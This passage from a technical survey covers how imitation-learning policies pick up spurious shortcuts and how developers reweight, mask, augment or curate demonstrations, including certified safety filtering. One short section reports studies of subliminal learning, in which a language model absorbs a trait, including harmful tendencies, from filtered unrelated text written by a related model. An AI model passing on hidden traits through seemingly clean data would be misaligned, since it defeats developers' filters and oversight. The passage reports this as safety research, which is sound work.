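| Method | Drives completed, with speed | Collisions, with speed | Drives completed, without speed | Collisions, without speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, latest image only | 42.7 | 48.4 | 9.2 | 84.7 |
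| Cloning, several images | 33.0 | 52.1 | 25.7 | 60.9 |
| Reweighted cloning, several images | 43.4 | 42.6 | 36.8 | 45.3 |
| DAgger, 120,000 expert queries | 35.2 | 60.0 | 28.3 | 62.7 |
| Boosting | 3.0 | 19.3 | 10.0 | 49.7 |

When the policy could read the car's speed, a policy trained with reweighting completed about as many drives as one trained without the earlier images, but had somewhat fewer collisions. The advantage of reweighting was much larger when the policy had to work out the speed from several images. Wen and colleagues also tried hiding past information from the policy, either by dropping earlier images at random during training or by training the network to discard information about the last action. Each method changed the number of completed drives by fewer than three compared with ordinary cloning from several images.

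Boosting repeatedly trains a policy and gives more weight to the frames it gets wrong. Its poor result suggests that a large error doesn't always mean a shortcut has failed. A frame can also be difficult because the camera's view is poor or the expert's action was partly random. The temporal-difference score in active sampling has a similar weakness, and Gupta and colleagues note that noisy transitions can have errors that training cannot remove.

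Held-out error would not have identified the better driver in the first CARLA setting. The reweighted policy's error across all held-out frames was about 10% higher than that of ordinary cloning from several images, although its error on the heavily weighted frames was 22% lower. In the setting without speed, the reweighted policy had the lower error on both groups of frames. It even had a lower unweighted error on the training data, which is the error ordinary cloning is trained to minimise. Ordinary training had therefore missed a better solution, which supports the suggestion by Gupta and colleagues that some confusion results from how networks train.

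Computing the weights requires no rollouts, but Wen and colleagues chose the settings of $f$ by comparing rewards in simulation. Success varied only between 41.3% and 43.4% when they set the weight on the selected frames to 4, 5 or 6. But with some larger weights, the car sometimes failed to stay in its lane because the policy had learned too little from ordinary frames. A developer who cannot run the policy would have to guess which weights are too large.

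Wrong labels are another risk. If the log of 10,000 frames also had 50 with mistaken actions that the small model failed to predict, those frames would make up only 0.5% of the log but a fifth of the frames with extra weight. Wen and colleagues did not encounter this problem, but their driving expert was a program, which makes fewer mistakes than human drivers do.

Unlike active sampling, this approach requires developers to identify the shortcut before training. If they can, they can compute the weights once and inspect them. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) proposes a new network architecture for the same problem of copied actions and describes purely offline solutions as understudied.

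### Why weights cannot break a perfect correlation

Suppose the dashboard light had no delay and agreed with the driver's action in every frame. A weighted training loss has the form

$$L_w(\pi) = \sum_i w_i\,\ell\big(\pi(x_i, z_i), a_i\big),$$

where $x_i$ is what the camera shows of the road in frame $i$, $z_i$ is the light, $a_i$ is the recorded action and $\ell$ is the loss on one frame. The shortcut is right in every frame, so each of its losses is zero, and zero multiplied by any weight is still zero. A policy that brakes for pedestrians can equal this score but cannot beat it.

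The same holds if the driver is sometimes inconsistent, so that no policy fits perfectly. Two policies that choose the same actions in every recorded frame have the same loss in each frame, and therefore the same total loss under any weights. Which one training produces depends on the network and the training algorithm, and networks tend to learn the simpler rule.

The scores fail for the same reason. A model given only the light as input would make no errors, so it would give every frame the same weight. Q-networks that had all learned the shortcut would give similar outputs, and any differences between them elsewhere would be unrelated to the light. Changing how often each frame is repeated also adds no frame in which the light doesn't match the road.

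Almost perfect correlations are nearly as difficult. If the light disagreed with the driver in two of the 10,000 frames, each of those frames would need a weight of about 155 for a sound policy with a 3% error rate to have a lower loss than a policy that relies on the light. At that weight, a large network could memorise the two frames and use the light for everything else.

Developers then need information from outside the recorded examples. An expert could say what to do in an edited scene, or someone could tell the learner which inputs to ignore. Gupta and colleagues mention imitation methods that train a varied set of policies for this situation and then use validation data to choose between them. That can work only if the validation data contains something the training data lacks, because otherwise the policies would still fit it equally well.

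### Masking with randomised starting states

Masking the dashboard light removes the shortcut even if the correlation is perfect, but someone has to know that the light is spurious. De Haan and colleagues look for the right mask by running policies or querying an expert. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues find it by choosing the expert's starting situations (*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, 2023).

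In a frame from the middle of a trip, most things are correlated with each other. For example, the light is correlated with the pedestrian because the driver braked when the pedestrian stepped out, and braking turned on the light. But if researchers place the pedestrian at a random distance at the start of a trip, no earlier event connects that distance to the light in the first frame. The distance still affects the camera image of the pedestrian and the driver's braking over the next few steps.

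The algorithm requires a representation in which each number describes one feature of the image. For each feature $o$, it looks for a variable $s$ of the starting state that meets two conditions:

- $s$ and the value of $o$ in the first frame are statistically dependent.
- $s$ and some action of the expert in the first $H$ steps are statistically dependent.

The algorithm keeps the feature if such a variable exists and masks it otherwise. The pedestrian's position in the image meets both conditions, with the starting distance as the variable. The light fails the first condition for every variable, so the algorithm masks it. The algorithm tests for dependence with Hoeffding's D, a statistic that can detect relationships of any shape, including ones a correlation coefficient would miss. It counts a dependence only if the statistic exceeds a small threshold.

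Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, as the number of expert runs grows without limit, the algorithm will not mask a feature that influences the expert. Here $H$ is a reaction time, not the length of the trip as before. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The expert and the system follow the same causal rules at every time step, so the first moments are informative about later ones.
- The expert responds only to features that reflect the system's underlying state.
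- The expert responds to each relevant feature within $H$ steps.
- Causal effects do not happen to cancel out exactly, and probabilities change smoothly with the starting state.
- Every possible starting state has some chance of occurring.

The guarantee covers only one kind of mistake. The algorithm may leave a spurious feature unmasked, although Pfrommer and colleagues show that randomising the starting state never makes this worse and sometimes corrects it. With a finite number of runs, the algorithm may also mask a true cause whose effect appears too rarely to exceed the threshold. If drivers responded to an ambulance in only one starting state in 10,000, the test could easily miss the dependence, and ambulances would then be masked from the policy.

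The algorithm was tested in two simulations, a pole balanced on a moving cart and a two-jointed arm reaching for a target. Both showed the expert's previous action in a corner of the image. In both, masking gave a much better policy than ordinary cloning. On the cart, it came close to a policy given images that a person had edited to cover the spurious feature. On the arm, it fell short of such a policy, probably because the learned representation did not separate the features cleanly.

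Masking needs no reward, expert queries or rollouts of the learned policy, but it does need expert runs from random starting states, with both the states and the images recorded. Pfrommer and colleagues also learned the image representation from runs of a random policy, which nobody would permit in traffic. Developers might replace those runs with logged images. They could also apply the test to logged trips, whose starting states vary naturally. The guarantee against masking true causes still holds there under the same kinds of assumption, but the algorithm would probably leave more spurious features unmasked, since something that happened before the trip could affect both the light and the traffic.

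### Hiding objects at random

A less demanding method hides each part of the scene from time to time, without deciding which parts are spurious. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2021) describes one version, called OREO. OREO first trains a network to compress each image into a grid and label every cell with one of 512 codes. Cells that show similar things, such as the paddles in Pong, tend to get the same or similar codes.

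During behaviour cloning, OREO drops each code with probability 0.5 and sets all the cells with that code to zero. It doubles the remaining values to keep the average size of the input the same. Because any given object is missing from about half the training examples, a policy that relied on it alone would often fail. Ordinary dropout hides individual cells at random, so neighbouring cells usually still reveal the object. After training, the policy receives the full input.

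Park and colleagues tested OREO on 27 Atari games with the previous action shown on the screen. On a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is a human player, its mean score was 105.6, compared with 73.2 for ordinary cloning, 79.0 for ordinary dropout and 91.7 for dropping random square blocks. The median rose less, from 44.1 to 51.2, so a few games account for much of the gain in the mean. OREO scored higher than ordinary cloning on 25 of the games but lower on Asterix and Breakout.

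In CARLA, after training on 150 demonstrations, the share of successful drives rose from 43% to 70% on routes with one turn. On the hardest task, with longer routes and moving obstacles, it rose from 18% to 30%, which is still far from safe. With only five demonstrations, OREO did worse than the simpler kinds of dropout, perhaps because the image codes were unreliable.

Park and colleagues used the same OREO settings for every game, taking the defaults from earlier work. This is an advantage for a developer without a simulator. In Pong, held-out accuracy again did not predict the score.

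Pfrommer and colleagues object that OREO weakens the policy's attention to a spurious feature but does not remove it. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not identify causes. It hides a pedestrian and a dashboard light each about half the time. When only the pedestrian is hidden, training still rewards the policy for using the light to predict the recorded action. OREO may therefore produce a policy that uses both, and the training data does not determine what that policy will do when the two point to different actions.

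None of these methods considers how much harm an error causes. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-aware Causal Representation for Trustworthy Offline Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, bring the cost $c$ into the way a policy represents what it sees. Their method, FUSION, defines the distance between two states as

$$d(s_1, s_2) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,|r_1 - r_2| + \lambda\,|c_1 - c_2| + \gamma\,W_2\big(P_1, P_2\big)\Big],$$

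where $r_i$, $c_i$ and $P_i$ are the reward, the cost and the distribution of next states when the policy acts in state $s_i$. $W_2$ measures how far apart two distributions are, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of cost. Training makes the distance between the network's internal descriptions of two states match $d$. For example, two scenes that differ only in the colour of a billboard should receive almost the same description, while a pedestrian in the road should change it a great deal.

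This distance may cause a problem because it depends on the policy's actions. Suppose a policy already brakes only when the dashboard light is on. Switching the light on changes what the car does, and so changes the reward, the cost and the next state. Scenes with the light on and off are then far apart under $d$, which favors keeping the light in the network's representation. Including cost in the representation also does not ensure that a whole trip stays within a budget, and neither does weighting single transitions.

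### Creating examples by recombination

Developers can also combine parts of different recordings into scenes that nobody recorded. *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues, 2024) describes CAIAC, a method that swaps objects between recordings when the robot's action does not affect them at that moment. If a robot arm is moving a kettle while a cabinet stands open, CAIAC can take the closed cabinet from another recording and leave the rest of the transition unchanged.

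To find such objects, CAIAC trains a network on the log to predict the next state of each object. The influence of the action on object $j$ in state $s$ is

$$C_j(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(s'_j \mid s, a)\;\|\;P(s'_j \mid s)\big)\Big],$$

where $s'_j$ is the object's next state and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much two predictions differ. If knowing the action hardly changes the prediction, $C_j(s)$ is close to zero and the object counts as unaffected. CAIAC then replaces its state and next state with those from another transition in which it was also unaffected. The new next state comes from a recording, so the network does not have to predict it.

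The researchers tested CAIAC in a kitchen simulation. In the demonstrations, a sliding cabinet was always open when the task was to open the microwave and always closed when the task was to move the kettle. They then tested both tasks with the cabinet closed. Without added examples, the policy could move the kettle but could not open the microwave. With CAIAC, it opened the microwave as reliably as it moved the kettle. Reweighting the demonstrations could not have guaranteed this, because none of them showed the microwave being opened while the cabinet was closed.

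Armengol Urpí and colleagues also trained on the full kitchen dataset and started each test with some of the other objects in unfamiliar positions. Success was much more uneven:

| Task | No added examples | CAIAC |
|---|---|---|
| Move the kettle | 7% | 81% |
| Open the microwave | 1% | 75% |
| Open the sliding cabinet | 7% | 14% |
| Turn on a burner | 1% | 13% |
| Switch on the light | 0% | 1% |
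| Open the hinged cabinet | 0% | 0% |

They suggest that the last four tasks remained difficult because the log contained no examples of them being performed from the robot's starting position. Exchanging background objects cannot add arm movements that are missing from the log. In another simulation, where a robot pushed two cubes, CAIAC made little difference with the full dataset but helped when only 20% of the data was available.

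The influence estimate has to be accurate. An earlier method, CoDA, exchanges objects in a similar way but estimates influence from the attention weights of a neural network. Armengol Urpí and colleagues found that its estimates of what the action affected were often wrong, so some of the examples it added were physically impossible. In the first kitchen test, it succeeded on only about 20% of attempts to open the microwave.

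CAIAC needs a person or another method to divide the state into objects in advance. It also assumes that objects rarely affect each other except through the robot, which is plausible for a kettle and a cabinet but not for cars in traffic. Even if the original objects did not interact, an exchanged one might. For example, a cabinet door could now be in the way of the arm. CAIAC does not check for this, and the paper acknowledges that a small share of the examples may be impossible.

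For behaviour cloning, the expert's action must also remain correct after the exchange. CAIAC tests whether the action affects an object, but not whether the object affected the expert's choice of action. A driver who brakes at a red light does not influence the light, so CAIAC could exchange it for a green one and keep the braking. A clone would then learn to stop at green lights. Offline reinforcement learning is less prone to this error if developers can recalculate the reward, because braking at a green light is physically possible and would earn a low reward.

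The dashboard light poses the opposite problem because the driver's action does influence it. CAIAC would therefore never exchange it while the driver was braking or releasing the pedal, so the new examples would preserve the link between the light and the brakes.

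## Choosing which demonstrations to keep

Developers can also leave whole demonstrations out of training. In robotics, a demonstration is a recording of somebody performing the task, usually by steering the robot remotely. Even a successful demonstration can make a policy worse. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an operator who picks up a spoon by the edge of its head. The operator succeeds, but the spoon may slip when a robot imitates the grip.

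Active sampling scores single transitions. Most of these methods instead score complete demonstrations, because a filter on single steps can remove the hardest part of a task. For example, the moment when a gripper should close is harder to predict than the movement towards the object, so a filter that favoured predictable steps would keep the approach and drop the grasp. Some methods need only the log, while others also need a few trusted demonstrations or rollouts of a first policy.

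### A score from the log alone

Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, propose a method called DemInf, which needs no rollouts or labels. It scores demonstrations by the mutual information between states $S$ and actions $A$, which is the amount by which knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the action:

$$I(S;A) = h(A) - h(A \mid S).$$

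Here $h$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Suppose a traffic light is red half the time. A driver who brakes at every red light and never at a green one scores one bit, because the actions vary but can be predicted perfectly from the light. A driver who does the wrong thing one time in ten scores 0.53 bits. A driver who never brakes is perfectly predictable but scores zero, because $h(A)$ is zero.

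DemInf estimates each demonstration's contribution to this quantity in three steps:

1. Train two networks to compress each state and each short sequence of actions into a few numbers.
2. For each recorded pair, find the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, where two pairs are near only if both their states and their actions are near. Count how many states lie within that distance regardless of their actions, and how many actions do regardless of their states. Low counts give a high score, because they mean that similar states rarely led to different actions and similar actions rarely came from different states.
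3. Average the scores over the demonstration, and drop the demonstrations with the lowest averages.

Hejna and colleagues tested DemInf on RoboMimic, a simulated benchmark with 300 demonstrations per task from operators of varying skill. When the task was to move a can, policies trained on the filtered data did over 10% better than policies trained on all the data. In Square, where the robot places a nut on a peg, DemInf was the only method tested that improved on training with all the data. When a real robot had to put a pen in a cup, training on all the data worked slightly better than training on the half that DemInf selected.

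DemInf's score can be high for the wrong reasons. A robot that pauses for a long time is easy to predict, so Hejna and colleagues recommend removing pauses first. They also assume that every demonstration succeeds. Mutual information measures association, so a spurious correlation, such as the one with the dashboard light, would also raise the score. A demonstration that breaks such a correlation may look unpredictable, and DemInf may drop it even though reweighting methods favour such examples.

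### A score from a trusted set

In Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, the developer supplies 10 to 20 demonstrations of the behaviour they want. The method, QoQ, first trains a policy on the whole log. For each recorded step, it then computes the gradient of $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, the direction in which the network's weights would have to move to make the recorded action more likely. It scales this gradient to length one, calls the result $g(s,a)$, and compares it with the gradients from the trusted set $V$:

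$$\text{score}(s,a) = \max_{(s',a') \in V}\; g(s',a')^\top g(s,a).$$

The score is close to 1 if learning from the recorded step would change the network in the same way as learning from some trusted step. QoQ uses the best match instead of the average because a trusted example of lifting an object doesn't help judge how well somebody reached for it. QoQ then averages the scores over each demonstration and keeps the demonstrations with the highest averages.

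In a simulated can task, half of the 200 demonstrations were failures. Given ten trusted demonstrations, QoQ selected steps from successful demonstrations 99.4% of the time. The resulting policy succeeded in 99.2% of trials, compared with 76.0% for the best competing method. When a real robot had to grasp a banana, the success rates were 86.7% with QoQ and 56.7% with the best competing method.

These two results are less useful to developers than they appear, because Lee and colleagues kept as many demonstrations as the log contained successes. A developer who knew which demonstrations had succeeded could delete the failures. A third experiment avoids this weakness. Its trusted set showed a banana being picked up and placed, and its log contained 80 demonstrations with other objects. A policy trained on the best-scoring half of the log succeeded with the banana 93.3% of the time, much more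 often than a policy trained on all 80 demonstrations.

### Learning from a first policy's failures

Chen and colleagues argue that people often cannot tell which demonstrations a robot will be able to repeat. Their method, Demo-SCORE, trains a policy on all the demonstrations, saves several versions during training and runs each one to collect rollouts. It then trains small classifiers on rollouts from the earlier versions to predict from the robot's state whether a rollout will succeed. It keeps the classifier that best predicts the outcomes of the last version's rollouts, to avoid one that has merely memorised a single version's rollouts. Finally, it drops the original demonstrations to which this classifier gives a low average chance of success.

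On a simulated task with a square nut, Demo-SCORE raised the average success rate from 79.9% to 94.4% with 100 rollouts from each of four versions. With ten rollouts from each of the first three versions and 50 from the last, the rate still reached 92.0%. On four tasks with a real two-armed robot, success rose by almost 30 percentage points on average. In one of these tasks, the method mostly dropped demonstrations in which operators approached a strawberry from above and kept those in which they approached it from the side, although they had succeeded both ways.

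Demo-SCORE needs both successes and failures to compare. When the first policy could not complete a task that involved filling a cup with jellybeans, Chen and colleagues divided the task into five parts and scored each one. After curation, the robot completed the full task 20% of the time. The classifier can also rely on features that accompany failure without causing it, which is the same error that causally confused policies make.

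### How CUPID calculates a demonstration's effect

*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha et al., 2025) instead estimates how the policy's success would change if one demonstration counted slightly more in training. It uses an influence function to approximate this from a single trained policy, because retraining the policy once for each demonstration would take too long.

Let $L(\theta)$ be the average training loss over $n$ demonstrations, with $\theta$ the weights that minimise it. Now give demonstration $\xi$, whose own loss is $\ell(\theta;\xi)$, a small extra weight $\varepsilon$. At the new minimum $\theta_\varepsilon$, the gradient of the total loss is zero:

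$$\nabla L(\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell(\theta_\varepsilon;\xi) = 0.$$

Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon = 0$ shows how the weights respond,

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -M^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(\theta;\xi),$$

where $M$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L$. As a simple example, suppose the policy is a single steering angle, fitted to ten recorded angles with half the squared error as the loss. The best fit is their average, say 2°. One of the recorded angles is 12°. Here $M = 1$, so the formula gives $12 - 2 = 10$. Removing this angle corresponds to $\varepsilon = -1/10$, and the predicted change in the policy is −1°. The other nine angles average 0.89°, so the true change is −1.11°.

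CUPID applies this to the expected return $J$, where a rollout $\tau$ has a return $R(\tau)$ of 1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. By the chain rule, the effect of the extra weight on $J$ is $\nabla J^\top\, d\theta/d\varepsilon$. The gradient $\nabla J$ seems to require a model of the robot's surroundings, since these help determine whether a rollout succeeds. But the log-probability of a trajectory is a sum of terms for the policy's actions and terms for how the world responds, and only the first kind depend on $\theta$. Therefore

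$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[R(\tau) \sum_{(s',a') \in \tau} \nabla \log \pi(a' \mid s')\Big].$$

The loss of a demonstration is also an average over its $H$ steps. Putting these together gives CUPID's score:

$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\frac{R(\tau)}{H} \sum_{(s',a') \in \tau}\; \sum_{(s,a) \in \xi} \psi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\Big],$$

$$\psi\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big) = -\nabla \log \pi(a' \mid s')^\top M^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(s,a).$$

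The term $\psi$ estimates how much more likely the policy would be to take action $a'$ in a rollout if the recorded step $(s,a)$ had more weight in training. CUPID adds these influences when the rollout succeeds and subtracts them when it fails. It can therefore rank demonstrations even if every rollout fails. Suppose one demonstration has a total influence of 0.8 on the actions in the failed rollouts and another has 0.1. Their scores are −0.8 and −0.1, so CUPID would drop the first before the second.

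The derivation assumes that training has reached an exact minimum and that $M$ is invertible, neither of which is generally true of large networks. Agia and colleagues approximate $M$ and compress the gradients to 4,000 numbers. Their main experiments use diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random one and have no simple formula for $\log \pi$. They replace $\log \pi$ with another function of the network's output, after finding that the more obvious substitute, the training loss, worked poorly. CUPID also scores each demonstration separately, so it ignores how demonstrations interact. The formula is well motivated, but because of these simplifications, the case for using it depends on experiments.

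### Bookshelf and TuckBox

Agia and colleagues tested two kinds of hidden fault with a real robot arm. In Bookshelf, the robot had to remove a book from a shelf. If another book lay on top of it, the robot had to pull vertically so that the upper book did not fall. The log linked the background colour to the type of pull:

| Background | Another book on top | Pull | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
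| White | No | Horizontal | 60 |
| White | Yes | Vertical | 20 |
| Dark | Yes | Vertical | 40 |

A policy trained on these data and tested with a white background succeeded only 44% of the time. It often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top. CUPID used 25 rollouts to find the demonstrations behind these failures, which were mostly horizontal pulls against a white background. Each of these demonstrations is correct, but there are too many of them. After curation, success rose to 84%. With 25 test runs for each policy, the 95% intervals are roughly 27–63% and 65–94%, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

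DemInf gained almost nothing on Bookshelf because it ranked the horizontal pulls higher, as they varied less. Demo-SCORE seems to have treated the book on top, which was present in the failed rollouts, as a sign of failure. Dropping demonstrations with a book on top would remove the only examples of the vertical pull and strengthen the spurious correlation.

In TuckBox, the robot had to move a recycling bin under a shelf. In 80 demonstrations it slid the bin, and in 40 it picked the bin up and moved it. Before testing, the researchers made sliding unreliable by changing the distribution of mass inside the bin, which the camera could not detect. The original policy always slid the bin and always failed. CUPID again used 25 rollouts, and the policies trained on its selections succeeded 84% to 88% of the time, about as often as when the researchers used their own knowledge to favour picking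 up. Demo-SCORE needs at least one successful rollout, so it could not run. DemInf rated the more varied pick-up demonstrations as lower in quality and removed examples of both strategies, so its policy continued to slide the bin.

Log-only scores can help when the problem is that some demonstrations are clumsy. In a third task, the robot tied a rope in a figure of eight, and the demonstrations ranged from smooth to hesitant. Both DemInf and CUPID improved the policy. Agia and colleagues also combined CUPID's score with a quality measure that ignores whether rollouts succeed. The combination did better than CUPID alone on the rope task but worse on Bookshelf and TuckBox.

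### Choosing demonstrations without running the policy

The TuckBox log would have been the same whether or not the bin was going to change. A method that uses only the log must therefore select the same demonstrations in both cases, and it can favor picking up only by chance or because someone has supplied a reason to. Bookshelf is easier because 20 demonstrations break the correlation. A developer who suspected the background could balance the log by hand without any rollouts, but CUPID has the advantage of not requiring that suspicion.

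Using the demonstrations as CUPID's rollouts would not work. Every demonstration succeeded, so every return would be 1. If training minimises $-\log \pi$, the gradients of $\log \pi$ over all the demonstrations sum to zero at the minimum, so every demonstration would score zero. In this setting, all of CUPID's information about what to drop comes from running the policy.

Those runs include the failures that a safety test is supposed to prevent. All 25 rollouts of the original policy in TuckBox failed, which matters little with a recycling bin but would be unacceptable with a car. If harm is rare, 25 rollouts will probably include none. Agia and colleagues' derivation would still hold if $R$ were minus the cost of an episode, but if no rollout included a collision, every cost and therefore every score would be zero.

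Simulator rollouts can replace real ones if the simulator reproduces the failure. A simulator might well have revealed the fault in Bookshelf, where the colours are visible and the falling book follows simple physics. In TuckBox, a simulator with the original bin would have shown sliding succeeding, and developers would have found the fault only if they had thought to vary the mass. *TUCO* (2026) describes a method for choosing simulated demonstrations that will help a real robot. The method scores demonstrations by their influence on successful rollouts recorded on the real robot, so it still needs real runs.

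The rollouts can come from a different policy than the one developers intend to release. Agia and colleagues used data selected with small diffusion policies to train $\pi_0$, a much larger robot model that had already learned from many tasks. It also did considerably better with the selected data than with all of the data. Developers could therefore run a smaller policy in a controlled setting first, but they would still have to run some policy under conditions like those after release.

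When no policy can run, a trusted set is the most promising substitute, provided it contains information that the log lacks. Ten demonstrations drawn at random from the TuckBox log would include about seven of sliding, so they would support the brittle strategy. But if an operator recorded ten new successes with the altered bin, most would probably show picking up, because sliding would often fail for the operator too. Recording them would require the operator to work under release conditions, but would not require running the untested policy. Lee and colleagues did not test QoQ on a spurious correlation or a change at deployment, so this use of it remains a hypothesis.

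In one experiment, the trusted set came from rollouts. A policy for opening a cabinet succeeded in five of 20 runs, and each demonstration was scored by its similarity to the successes minus its similarity to the 15 failures. The demonstrations selected this way produced a better policy than the full log. Developers might be able to use recordings of earlier accidents in the same way, even if another policy or a person caused the accidents.

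### When every demonstration helps

Agia and colleagues found that removing almost any demonstration of the Square task made their diffusion policy worse, even when they started with those from the least skilled operators. Hejna and colleagues had improved performance on the same task by filtering demonstrations, but they used a simpler network and camera images, whereas the diffusion policy received object positions directly. A demonstration that harms one policy may therefore help another.

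Other tasks gave different results. On Lift, where the robot only has to raise a cube, about 15% of the data was enough for the best performance. On Transport, which requires two arms to cooperate, policies trained on less than a third of the data outperformed a published policy trained on all of it. Agia and colleagues hypothesize that filtering helps most when a task requires precision.

None of these methods reliably determines how many demonstrations to remove. Agia and colleagues compared different amounts by training about 500 policies and running each 500 times in simulation. Lee and colleagues recommend trying several amounts, but a developer who cannot run the policies has no dependable way to choose between them. Removing too many demonstrations is also a safety risk because the policy sees fewer kinds of situation during training, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Without rollouts,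 keeping a demonstration is usually wiser unless there is a specific reason to drop it, such as a recorded failure or a known imbalance.

### Content filters for language models

Developers of language models often filter training text to remove examples of an unwanted trait, but a model can still pick up the trait from text that appears unrelated to it. In July 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported an example in *Subliminal Learning*. They prompted a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, discarded any output that contained anything else, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model then named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. Harmful tendencies also passed between models, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The effect generally required both models to start from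 the same or closely matched weights, so the risk applies mainly to filtered text from a related model. Later in 2025, Schrodi and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, traced most of the transfer to the few places where models with different traits would have written different tokens. They also found that small changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, usually suppressed it. Besides filtering the data, developers therefore need to know which model wrote it and to test the model they train on it.

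## Filtering for safety with a statistical guarantee

None of the filters in the previous section limits how many bad examples remain in the data. Certified safety curation does this for one kind of bad example, a trajectory whose cost exceeds the budget. Haroon and Fleming describe the method in a preprint from September 2026. Developers with a label for every trajectory could simply delete the unsafe ones. This method suits developers who cannot write a reliable cost function and have time to judge only a small part of the log. It has five steps, none of which runs a policy:

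1. Learn a safety value for each state from people's comparisons of short clips.
2. Average this value over each trajectory to give the trajectory a score.
3. Draw 200 trajectories at random from the log and label each one as over or under budget.
4. Use these labels to test a series of score thresholds, from the strictest to the loosest, and stop at the first failure.
5. Clone the trajectories above the last threshold that passed. If none passed, refuse to certify.

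### Scoring trajectories

In the first step, a labeller sees two clips and says which is safer. A network assigns each state $s$ a value $V(s)$, and the model predicts the labeller's answer from the sums of these values:

$$\Pr(A \text{ is safer than } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \qquad d = \sum_{s \in A} V(s) - \sum_{s \in B} V(s).$$

For example, if clip A's values add up to 2 more than clip B's, the predicted chance that the labeller prefers A is 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded answers as likely as possible. Haroon and Fleming used 1,000 pairs of 30-step clips for each task and averaged the values of three networks.

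The comparisons constrain only the sum of the state values in each clip. If the network rated one state in a clip 5 points too high and another 5 points too low, its prediction for that clip would not change. The values of single states are therefore unreliable, but a trajectory's score is the average over several hundred states, so many of the errors cancel out. In the experiments, the rank correlation between score and true cost ranged from −0.55 to −0.93, so high-scoring trajectories usually had low costs, but some unsafe ones also scored well.

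### Testing one threshold after another

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) introduced the testing procedure for models that are already trained. For example, an image classifier might list every object whose estimated probability exceeds some threshold, and its users might want at most 10% of the listed objects to be wrong. For each candidate threshold, the procedure first assumes that the error rate is above 10%. It then calculates a p-value, which is an upper bound on the chance of getting a result at least as good on labelled data if that assumption were true. A threshold passes if its p-value is at most $\delta$.

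Testing many thresholds raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. Haroon and Fleming test up to twelve, which keep the top 15%, 20% and so on up to 70% of the log. The usual correction would divide $\delta$ by twelve and make every test much harder to pass. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this correction is unnecessary if the tests follow an order fixed in advance and stop at the first failure.

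To see why, consider the first threshold in the order whose selection is too unsafe. All earlier selections are acceptable, so the procedure can choose an unacceptable one only if it passes this threshold, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. The argument holds even if the unsafe share rises and falls as the threshold loosens.

### A worked example

Suppose a log contains 1,000 trajectories and the strictest threshold selects the 150 with the highest scores. The developers want at most a quarter of these to be unsafe, so $\alpha = 0.25$, and they allow a 10% chance of error, so $\delta = 0.1$. A quarter of 150 is 37.5, so the selection exceeds the limit if 38 or more of its trajectories are unsafe.

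On average, 30 of the 200 labelled trajectories fall in the selection. Suppose exactly 30 do. If the selection contains 38 unsafe trajectories, the chance that $k$ of the 30 are unsafe is

$$\Pr(k) = \frac{\binom{38}{k}\binom{112}{30-k}}{\binom{150}{30}}.$$

This is the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement from a finite collection. The p-value is the chance of finding no more unsafe labels than the developers found.

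| Unsafe labels among the 30 | Chance of exactly this number | p-value | Result at $\delta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | Pass |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.022 | Pass |
| 4 | 0.046 | 0.068 | Pass |
| 5 | 0.094 | 0.162 | Fail |

The developers can certify the selection if at most four of the 30 labels are unsafe. Five is too many, even though it is only 17% of the sample, because a selection with 38 unsafe trajectories would produce five or fewer unsafe labels about 16% of the time. If the selection contained more than 38, a low count would be even less likely, so the p-values in the table cover the worst case. Under the usual correction for twelve tests, the limit would be two unsafe labels.

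After a pass, the developers test the top 200 trajectories, about 40 of which have labels, and continue until a test fails. They do not need new labels for each test.

Starting with a stricter threshold might not help, because the selection would contain fewer labeled trajectories. If only ten of the top 50 trajectories had labels, that selection would pass only if none of the ten were unsafe. If 10% of the trajectories in each selection were unsafe, this one would pass 31% of the time, compared with 85% for a selection of 150 with 30 labels.

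### What the guarantee covers

Let $S$ be the selection that the procedure returns and $U(S)$ its true unsafe share. The guarantee is

$$\Pr\big[\text{the procedure certifies } S \text{ and } U(S) > 0.25\big] \le 0.1.$$

The probability is over the random choice of the 200 trajectories to label. The guarantee requires no assumptions about how the log was collected or how good the scores are. Poor scores lead to more refusals, but the limit on false certificates still holds. The guarantee applies only to the trajectories in this log, and it assumes that the labels are correct and that the developers fixed the scores and thresholds before drawing the sample.

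The guarantee also covers only one draw. If the developers drew a new sample after each failed test, a selection with too many unsafe trajectories would eventually pass by chance. In the worked example, a selection with 38 unsafe trajectories has a 6.8% chance of passing one test, but about an even chance of passing at least one of ten.

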